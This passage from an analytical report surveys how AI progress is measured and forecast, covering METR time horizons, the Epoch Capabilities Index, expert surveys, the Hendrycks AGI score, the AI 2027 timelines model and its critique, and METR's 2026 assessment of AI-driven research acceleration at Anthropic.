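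The formula allows comparisons between models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a newer one scores 73%, which makes the newer model one unit more capable. On a hard test that the old model never took, the newer model scores 27% and the latest model scores 50%, so the latest model is one unit more capable than the newer one and two units more capable than the old one. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 tests at once, using 1,324 scores.

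The best models gained about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The scores also predict METR's time horizons fairly well, and under the formula that links them, 0.55 units a year corresponds to a horizon that doubles about every four months. This agreement is some evidence that the pace METR found isn't specific to its own tasks.

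The index assumes one number can describe a model's ability. Ho and colleagues say this isn't true but assume it for simplicity. For instance, Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding test and worse on one that involved images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. Estimates of test difficulty are also least certain for the newest tests, on which few models have scored well.

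### Has progress accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early results, checked the curve's predictions against later ones, then added another result to the early set and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their errors in predicting results up to six months ahead. This is a better test for forecasting than how well each curve fits past data, since a flexible curve can fit that data closely and still predict badly.

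On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 had clearly sped up. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Epoch AI doesn't attribute this to the written steps alone, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

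WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't trained models for those conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change. The other three measures cover mostly programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

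Several curves that keep accelerating predicted almost as well as the two straight lines. Their forecasts differ little from those of the straight lines over six months, but enormously over ten years. Two straight lines imply that the pace rose once and then stayed steady, while a hyperbola implies infinite ability at a fixed date. The comparison therefore supports a faster pace since 2024, but it doesn't show whether the pace will keep rising.

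### Surges or gradual improvement

How quickly AI becomes reliable at a particular job depends on the slope β as well as on the trend in the best models' horizons. Suppose the best model has a 20% chance of completing a certain task. With METR's usual slope, the horizon has to grow 25-fold before the chance reaches 80%. At 3.6 months per doubling, this takes about 17 months. In that time, the best models go from usually failing at tasks of that length to usually completing them, but they still fail at much longer ones. People whose work consists of such tasks would see AI improve rapidly at their jobs. If β were half as large, the same change would take 33 months, and AI would be improving at tasks of many different lengths at once.

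Nguyen and Fithian report that an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues at MIT covered a broad range of economically relevant tasks and found that the time a task takes people only weakly predicted whether AI succeeded at it. This suggests that AI is improving gradually at ordinary work tasks of all lengths, rather than in a surge that reaches short tasks first and long ones later.

It also makes the time horizon a poor measure for that work. With METR's usual slope, raising a model's success rate on a task from 50% to 60% lengthens its horizon by a factor of 1.6. If the slope, β, were 0.2, the same improvement would lengthen it by a factor of 7.6, so small changes in performance would produce large changes in the horizon. METR had a related problem with questions about videos, where AI success was only weakly correlated with the time a task takes humans, though the correlation is strong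 on its software tasks.

### What the tests leave out

METR designed its tasks to be clear and self-contained so that it could compare people and machines fairly, but most jobs are neither. The 2025 paper scored tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* lists several of them. For example, a mistake may be impossible to undo, or each attempt may use up a scarce resource. It may also be hard to tell whether an action caused a result or whether the work has succeeded. Models did much worse on the messier tasks.

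Automatic marking has a similar effect. METR found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. A program can pass all its tests even if a colleague would refuse to use it.

Some critics think the chart mainly tracks what AI companies have been training their models to do. *How to game the METR plot* found only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most when it was published, so passing one or two more could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine learning problems, which OpenAI had said it was targeting. The post argues that progress on skills companies are working hard to improve is unlikely to generalise to others, though it doesn't accuse them of training for the chart. The steady pace on WeirdML fits this argument.

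METR found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, although the time horizons differed greatly between fields. This is the best evidence that fast progress isn't confined to software. But METR could include only fields that had tasks with clear answers and known human completion times, so progress may be slowest in the fields it left out.

Data from inside companies avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's coding agents perform in AI research. Newsroom America reports that the agents did worse on tasks set by employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, at an 80% success rate, for September 2026. He compared this estimate with OpenAI's and Google's own figures, and his ratios imply horizons on real work of about 12 minutes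 at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible, which could greatly affect the horizon at an 80% success rate. If one task in ten is impossible, the model has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with METR's usual slope its 80% horizon falls by more than half. If 19% are impossible, the horizon shrinks by a factor of about 30, and at 20% or more the model can't reach 80% at any task length. So a gap as large as the one Naam reports doesn't by itself prove that the models are bad at real work. Impossible tasks don't as easily explain his other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from benchmark trends, unless employees were also setting more of them.

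### Tasks that need judgement

Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning unusually well because a computer can check an answer immediately. It may take months to find out whether a researcher chose the right project. Cotra identified this kind of slow feedback as her largest uncertainty about training compute, and it may explain why progress in software doesn't carry over fully to work that depends on judgement.

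For its November update, METR tested models on designing evaluations and rating philosophical arguments. Its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at rating the arguments. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 had included a similar set of conceptual arguments, along with a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

Newsroom America reports that METR rated the evaluation designs by newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Yet none of the designs was found to be useful, which suggests that METR's bar was lower than what its staff would want in practice. The ratings show that models improved over the year, but not by how much, so they can't be used to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks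 like these to remain hard to establish.

Models still do badly at judgement, but they went from clearly below METR's bar to around it in about a year, so their current weakness doesn't show that good judgement is far away. However, a few tasks rated by one organisation's staff are weak evidence for a forecast in either direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short, but said that much more work was needed. These results also matter for predictions that AI will soon take over AI research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

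### Why the scales have no human-level mark

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how many hours it takes people, but people themselves have no position on this scale, so it doesn't show how many hours an AI would have to reach to do everything an expert can do.

The time horizon that human-level AI would need depends partly on how much human work consists of long tasks. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task in METR's sense is one that nobody can easily split, such as fixing a complex system in which each repair reveals another fault. If people can divide most work into pieces of a week or less, the newest models may already have a long enough horizon for much of it. If running a company or developing a scientific theory is a single task lasting years, the required horizon is far longer.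 Nobody has measured how much human work can be split into short tasks.

The forecast also depends on the required success rate. If human-level AI must complete week-long tasks 99% of the time instead of half the time, then with METR's usual slope it needs a 50% horizon of about 8,300 hours, or 7.7 more doublings from 40 hours. At the current pace, this adds 28 months to the forecast. Many people don't succeed at 99% of their week-long tasks, so this standard may be too strict, but neither 50% nor 99% is based on evidence about what human-level AI requires.

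The Epoch Capabilities Index has no human-level mark either. The scale in Ho and colleagues' paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, but another test would have worked as well. The published index uses the same method with rescaled numbers. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a score of about 4.4 on the paper's scale, which is three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They also ask which tasks a system could perform if it were ahead of today's best by twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but the index doesn't show this. A forecaster could give people the same tests and place the people on the same scale as AI systems, as chess ratings do for players and programs. This would show when AI matches people on those tests, but not when it can do every job, just as beating the world chess champion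 showed only that a program could play better chess.

Lewis's point that equal steps on a scale aren't equal gains in ability also applies to success rates. For a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, going from no successes to a few could change the world. That step might matter much more than going from a few to many, even if it looks smaller on a chart of success rates.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents that carry out long tasks, reports METR's doubling time as a measurement and does not treat it as a law. Forecasting a date also requires choosing an endpoint. For example, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when AI could replace a company's human researchers, a threshold that no time horizon defines. By contrast, METR's evaluation-design task has an endpoint, because METR's staff can say whether a design is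 good enough for them to use, but no one has measured how fast models are approaching it.

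## Estimates of how much of the distance has been covered

Some forecasters don't look for a human-level mark on a test and instead estimate what share of the distance AI has already covered. If AI covered a share f in the past T years and keeps the same pace, then

time remaining = T ÷ f − T

At a constant rate, a field that covered a tenth of the distance in 20 years would need another 180 years. The weak point is the estimate of the fraction covered, which still depends on some idea of the endpoint.

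### Asking researchers about their own fields

In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that AI had come 5–10% of the way to human level in the previous 20 years, at least in work on probability, the area he knew best from his time as an AI researcher. A few others at a conference that summer roughly agreed. Until 2017, Hanson asked experts he met at talks and workshops the same question. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it 20 years earlier, because anyone looking back can pick out areas that happened to go well.

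The table gives some of the answers, which AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* collects. The last column applies the formula above.

| Subfield | Respondent | Share covered in 20 years | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie (2013) | 20% | 80 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan (2012) | 10% | 180 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell (2012) | 5% | 380 |
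| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar (2014) | under 1% | over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt (2017) | under 0.5% | over 3,980 |

About 15 people answered, typically saying that 5% of the distance had been covered in the previous 20 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a median wait of 372 years from 2020, which would put human-level AI in 2392. An answer of 5% in 2012 implies the same wait, because the whole distance would take 400 years at that rate, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020.

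The figure assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. HLMI requires even the slowest subfield to reach that level, so Husfeldt's answer would mean almost 4,000 years. At the other extreme, two experts said constraint satisfaction programs, which find solutions that obey a set of rules, had reached human level 20 years earlier.

In a larger 2016 survey, machine learning researchers answered much the same question about the time they had worked in their subfield. Their answers implied much shorter waits, especially among newcomers.

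| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |

AI Impacts offers two explanations. The first is that most of the progress may have been recent, so people who joined recently would have seen a faster average pace. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents did say progress was accelerating. The second is that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The 2016 survey also left out subfields outside machine learning, such as analogical reasoning, that could turn out to matter.

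### A straight line across four centuries

Extending the line for 372 years assumes that AI will keep progressing at the pace of the years the experts described. During those years, the price of computation fell tenfold about every eight years. If this continued until 2392 and spending on the largest training run grew with the world economy, at 3.5% a year, developers could afford about 10⁵³ times as much computation as GPT-3 used, or 10⁷⁶ FLOP. Erdil's upper limit for the search that produced the human brain is 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Taken literally, the estimate implies that human researchers would need more than 10³⁰ times as much computation as evolution did.

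Computing would reach physical limits long before then. But if its growth stops, progress may not continue at the pace the experts observed, and a straight-line forecast would then give the wrong date for a different reason.

The same calculation gives more plausible results for the 2016 survey. A wait of 142 years implies about 10⁴³ FLOP, somewhat above Cotra's evolution anchor, and a wait of 36 years implies about 10²⁸ FLOP, which matches her lifetime anchor.

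A defender of the long estimate can reply that AI lacks ideas rather than computing power, that Moravec's forecast failed for this reason, and that a vast surplus of computing power will be useless if the ideas take four centuries to find. This is a fair reply from someone who thinks the rate of new ideas doesn't depend on hardware. It is harder for Hanson to make, since he has suggested that better hardware lets researchers explore better algorithms.

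The experts also didn't say what unit they were measuring distance in. Time horizons show how much the unit can matter. In early 2025, after about six years of progress, the best horizon was 50 minutes, or 0.5% of a work-month. Linear extrapolation from there would put a work-month nearly 1,200 years away. Less than two years later, models could complete tasks of about 40 hours, which is 24% of a work-month. Progress that is steady when measured in doublings will look like almost no progress in hours until shortly before the end.

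### What the subfields have done since

Language processing is the clearest test of these estimates. Cardie's answer implied that it would reach human level in 2093. In 2016, Henry Kautz put progress at only 10%, which implied 2196. But Mitchell listed translation among the easier tasks for machines in 2021, and language models now write, summarise and answer questions well enough that researchers mostly use language to set them harder problems. Even if some gaps remain, the subfield didn't need 80 more years to cover most of the distance.

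AI also improved at analogical reasoning faster than expected. Mitchell's research used puzzles in which a program sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. In an informal trial in the early 2020s, a general-purpose language model solved nine out of ten. These puzzles test only a small part of analogical reasoning, but no one would have expected this result from her estimate of 5% in 20 years.

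Results in robotics give less reason to reject the estimates. A two-minute time horizon for making coffee is compatible with Dollar's view that grasping had a very long way to go, although it can't confirm a figure of 1%. There is no comparable measure for explanations that people can understand.

The misses could mean that the experts underestimated how far their fields had come or that the pace increased. The straight-line extrapolation assumes a constant pace, although four of the nine experts who commented on the pace said it was rising, and Kautz had seen a noticeable acceleration in language over the previous five years.

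Hanson himself said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that we don't have a good sense of how much research human-level AI still requires, which is a reason to distrust the shares. He also rejected AI researchers' 50-year forecasts, partly because people are overconfident about things that are abstract and far away. The same overconfidence could affect estimates of the share of the distance covered, since that share is at least as abstract as a date.

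### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses tests in place of the expert's impression. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The abilities it tests come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The framework has ten areas, each worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

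| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
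| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

Both models scored zero on memory storage, the ability to learn and retain new information, such as the name of a person the user introduced yesterday. Retrieval covers how fluently a model recalls information and whether it makes things up, and both models scored zero on the second part.

The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that rate, it would reach 95% in autumn 2028 and 100% in early 2029. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives a similar forecast of a 50% chance of reaching at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, has since said that newer models made him more confident in the forecast.

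The separate areas look less promising than the total. GPT-5 scored no higher than GPT-4 in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed, which account for 23 of the 43 missing points. The gains came largely from mathematics, reasoning and hearing, and mathematics is already at its maximum score. Extending each area's trend gives no date for AGI, because the trends in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed are flat. Khoja and Hiscott expect business-as-usual research and engineering to close most of the remaining gaps, which may be right, but the scores don't show it. A forecaster has to estimate how long each gap will take to close, as the scenario *AI 2027* does for AI research.

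No score is available for a 2026 model. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the November 2026 paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still uses scores from the 2025 table. Other results suggest that the total score has risen. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, the ability to work out unstated rules from feedback. ARC-AGI-3 tests something similar by putting a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that the model needed fewer actions than people did, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that this was true on 96% of levels.

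GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same test with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Whether the model has a given ability can therefore depend on what the tester counts as part of the model. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists the treatment of memory, the weights, and the rule for combining the areas among the choices that the Hendrycks framework leaves open.

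### Whether half the abilities are half the work

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine areas shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 32%. The framework also leaves out six physical and sensory areas that appear in the psychological theory it draws on. If these six had the same weight as each of the original ten and GPT-5 scored zero on them, its total would be 36%.

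Adding up the area scores is also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions should count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the plain average. One simple alternative is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which gives zero if any area is zero. By that rule, neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 had covered any of the distance. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with 90% on their own total but no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores.

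The score would not measure the share of work remaining under any choice of weights. One new training method might add all ten points for memory storage within a year, or the last point for general knowledge might take a decade. Hendrycks and colleagues also state that the score does not measure how many jobs AI can do. Developers can also work around a missing ability. The paper describes models using very long inputs as a substitute for memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues expected to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A year later, models could complete tasks that take people a week, though they may not have needed a week of memory, since they work faster than people.

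### Newman's receding finish line

The software engineer Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, raises the more basic objection that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve them, so progress makes the remaining distance look longer. In one of his examples, cancer researchers first looked for drugs that could kill cancer cells, then found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, and eventually understood that cancer was many diseases. Today's treatments would have amazed a doctor in the 1970s, but the list of known requirements for a cure has also grown.

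A percentage can even fall while AI improves. Suppose that a list has ten abilities and AI has six of them, or 60%. If mastering two more reveals five that nobody had listed, AI has eight out of fifteen, or 53%. The effect on the date depends on how many new requirements each solved one reveals:

time remaining = abilities missing ÷ (abilities solved per year × (1 − new ones revealed per ability solved))

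If AI lacks ten required abilities and gains two each year, it will reach human level in five years, provided the list is complete. If each ability gained reveals 0.5 new requirements on average, it will take ten years, and if the average is 0.9, it will take 50. If the average is one or more, the list will not get shorter.

The list of requirements can't grow forever, because a human brain has finitely many abilities. The list can also shrink. Newman notes that five years before GPT-4, almost anyone would have said that a top mark in the Advanced Placement biology exam required substantial reasoning, but GPT-4 apparently managed it with shallow reasoning and a huge store of knowledge. The biggest gap in the 2025 scores, long-term memory, was already known in 2023, when Newman said he knew of no argument that larger models of the same kind would gain it. If requirements were multiplying quickly,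 the main obstacle would probably be one that nobody had named two years earlier.

### Uneven abilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because there is no threshold of capability at which AI's effects suddenly change. The unevenness of AI's abilities supports their argument. A system that beats people in 80% of domains may be close to AGI if the other 20% are minor skills that developers have neglected, but far from it if they include learning from experience, which many of the other skills depend on in real work. The 80% figure also depends on how finely the domains are divided. If the system beats people in every area of mathematics, counting mathematics as five domains instead of one raises the figure without changing the system.

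In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought "we're there". AGI Society points out that neither defined AGI or gave a test for it, and that no generally accepted test exists. If AGI were a clear milestone, people in the industry could agree on whether they had passed it.

"Every task" is still a coherent endpoint, because a system that reaches human level in everything scores 100% under any weights and any division into domains. The choices that move GPT-5's score between 0% and 57% would not affect the score of such a system, so people can forecast HLMI without accepting any particular scale. This answers the objection that the target is meaningless, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's point about its importance, since AI could transform most work long before it mastered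 the last task.

### Tasks that are easy for people

The remaining gaps include tasks that few people would think to list. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 elementary questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. At least one model had already failed each question, and at least three of four people had correctly answered the original question in each group.

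The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%. Errors in seeing accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to fix them. When Gemini 4 Carbon used more reasoning, its consistent success rate rose by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but only 3 on visual ones.

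People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects, one of the models' weakest tasks. Ranking tasks by how hard they are for people therefore doesn't show which abilities AI will gain last.

Although the questions are described as easy for people, individuals got 91% of the original ones right, a lower score than the best models got on the whole set. Nobody gave people the 16-answer test. Someone who is right 91% of the time would pass it 21% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but real mistakes probably cluster on particular questions, as the models' did. The exam is therefore good evidence that models still fail in odd places, but weak evidence that they are less reliable than people. Some of these failures are also disappearing quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 passed the 16-answer test on 50% of groups, and its successor,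 5.2, passed it on 74%.

Other tests of vision could lead a forecaster to conclude either that AI has covered nearly all of the distance to human vision or that it has barely started. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 518 questions about images that at least 85% of people answered correctly, and found only two that nine or more of eleven strong models got wrong. In *GestaltBench* (2026), where the viewer has to combine local cues into a whole, seven people averaged 66% on a sample of the items, while every model had a median of 8% or less across the twelve kinds of task.

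## Forecasts built on the automation of AI research

HLMI covers every task, and no measure of progress does. Some forecasters therefore choose a nearer endpoint, the automation of AI research, and expect the automated researchers to develop whatever AI still lacks. Their forecasts have two stages:

time to human-level AI = time until AI research is automated + distance left at that point ÷ pace after automation

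The automation of AI research is easier to forecast than the automation of every job. Much of the work is programming, a skill that models are good at and that METR measures. Whether machines have taken over the research can also be tested in practice. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, predicts when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. This means AI that a company would choose over a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

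The second stage depends on how much faster research then becomes. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a METR pilot study, mentions economic models in which automation compresses many years of progress into months. Suppose AI still lacks abilities that people would need 20 years to develop at the old pace. Developing them would take two years if automation made research ten times as fast, or eight years if it made research 2.5 times as fast. For abilities that would have taken people a century, the figures are 10 and 40 years. A large enough speed-up makes the unknown distance matter less, but the forecaster then has to know the size of the speed-up.

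### The two methods in AI 2027

In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and far surpasses people by the end of the year. In a supplement, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic forecast the first step, which they called the superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding work of AI research about 30 times as fast as people and much more cheaply.

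Their first method extends METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, until it reaches the length that a superhuman coder would need. These were the main settings:

| Setting | Central value |
|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 15 minutes |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9) |
| Required horizon | 1.5 months (Jurkovic) or 10 years (Lifland) |
| Shape of the curve | About 40% on a constant doubling time, 40% on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last |
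| Time for the AI to become cheap enough | A few months |
| Effect of AI on the speed of research | 1.1-fold at the start, then rising |

The two required horizons differ by a factor of 80 because each forecaster chose one by judgement. Lifland chose a long one to allow for the difference between METR's tidy tasks and real work.

The forecasters preferred the second method, which starts from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning that METR built. They estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added time for each gap between saturating it and doing the job. The gaps included handling large codebases, working without outside feedback and running several projects at once. They also added time for gaps they had not listed.

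date of superhuman coder = date of saturation + time to close each gap

Only the doubling time and the RE-Bench scores measure the pace of progress. The required horizon, the list of gaps and the time for each gap are all estimates about the endpoint. Listing the gaps lets other people dispute them one by one, which they can't do with a single figure such as ten years. But the list could still grow as AI improves, as Newman's account of other hard problems suggests.

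Lifland and Jurkovic's medians were 2027 and 2028. The forecasting company FutureSearch, which chose its own settings, got 2032.

### The dispute over the curve

In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the supplement. It concentrated on the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the time needed for n doublings is

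4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months

This total stays below 45 months for any starting point and endpoint. When one reader changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for the superhuman coder still fell in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The table applies the formula to both starting points, leaving out the effect of AI on research.

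| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

In the last column, a forecaster's choice of curve nearly determines the date, and the present state of AI and the choice of endpoint hardly affect it.

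Lifland and Jurkovic's main argument for the curve was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, since a beginner can get through a week's programming with tutorials, but a year-long project takes someone with years of experience. titotal also found two accelerating curves that fit METR's data about equally well, one giving an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months by then.

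The model also conflicted with Jurkovic's own estimate that AI had sped up research by 3% to 30%. When titotal ran the model's equation backwards, it implied that research was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022.

Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of the criticisms and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that a graph they had shared as the model's forecast didn't closely represent it, and that their date for the saturation of RE-Bench fitted badly with the time-horizon trend. They kept the accelerating curve, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one day to ten. They thought that a forecast has to include important effects even when nobody has data on them, and that theirs was the least bad available. A revised version had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the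 end of 2027.

One defender described the model as a check that the scenario didn't contradict reasonable assumptions, not as the source of its dates. That is a fair description, but it means the model gives little reason to expect 2027 to anyone who doesn't already share the assumptions. titotal's critique shows that the data don't favor 2027 over other dates, not that the date is wrong.

Later data haven't settled which curve is right, because estimates of the 80% horizon differ by more than the curves do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes when it came out, 20 months before October 2026. From there, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months would give a horizon of about 5 hours by October 2026, and a shrinking doubling time would give about 12. At METR's usual ratio, a 50% horizon of a working week suggests an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, while Naam's estimate for September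 was 26.7 hours.

### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced both methods in December 2025. Its new model forecasts a series of milestones, starting with the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. When one reader changed the model so that every doubling of the horizon was as hard as the last, it put the Automated Coder in 2042.

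In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their group's scenario with events. They found that the quantities forecast in it were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains why the forecasts moved earlier in April 2026. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, mostly because of METR's new measurements. He also moved the endpoint, cutting the required 80% horizon from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, the second change alone makes the forecast date about six months earlier.

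By August the group had concluded that it wasn't clear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would do. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assumed that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

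time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. These values imply 4.2 doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028. Using the full model's required uplift of 32 adds less than four months.

With this measure, the forecast depends more on the starting point than on the endpoint. In a METR trial, AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this estimate was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average uplift of 4. At five months per doubling, an uplift of 1.2 puts the Automated Coder 33 months away, and an uplift of 4 puts it 13 months away.

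Better data on uplift are hard to get. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes new evidence on how much AI speeds up developers, but METR now considers its trial method unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

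The group also tried a third method, which extrapolates AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but the group's members still disagreed. Kokotajlo's overall median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after October 2070.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

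These forecasts all assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, but outsiders had little evidence of how far this had gone. On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of this speedup at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

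METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

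When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, while other causes probably contributed more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

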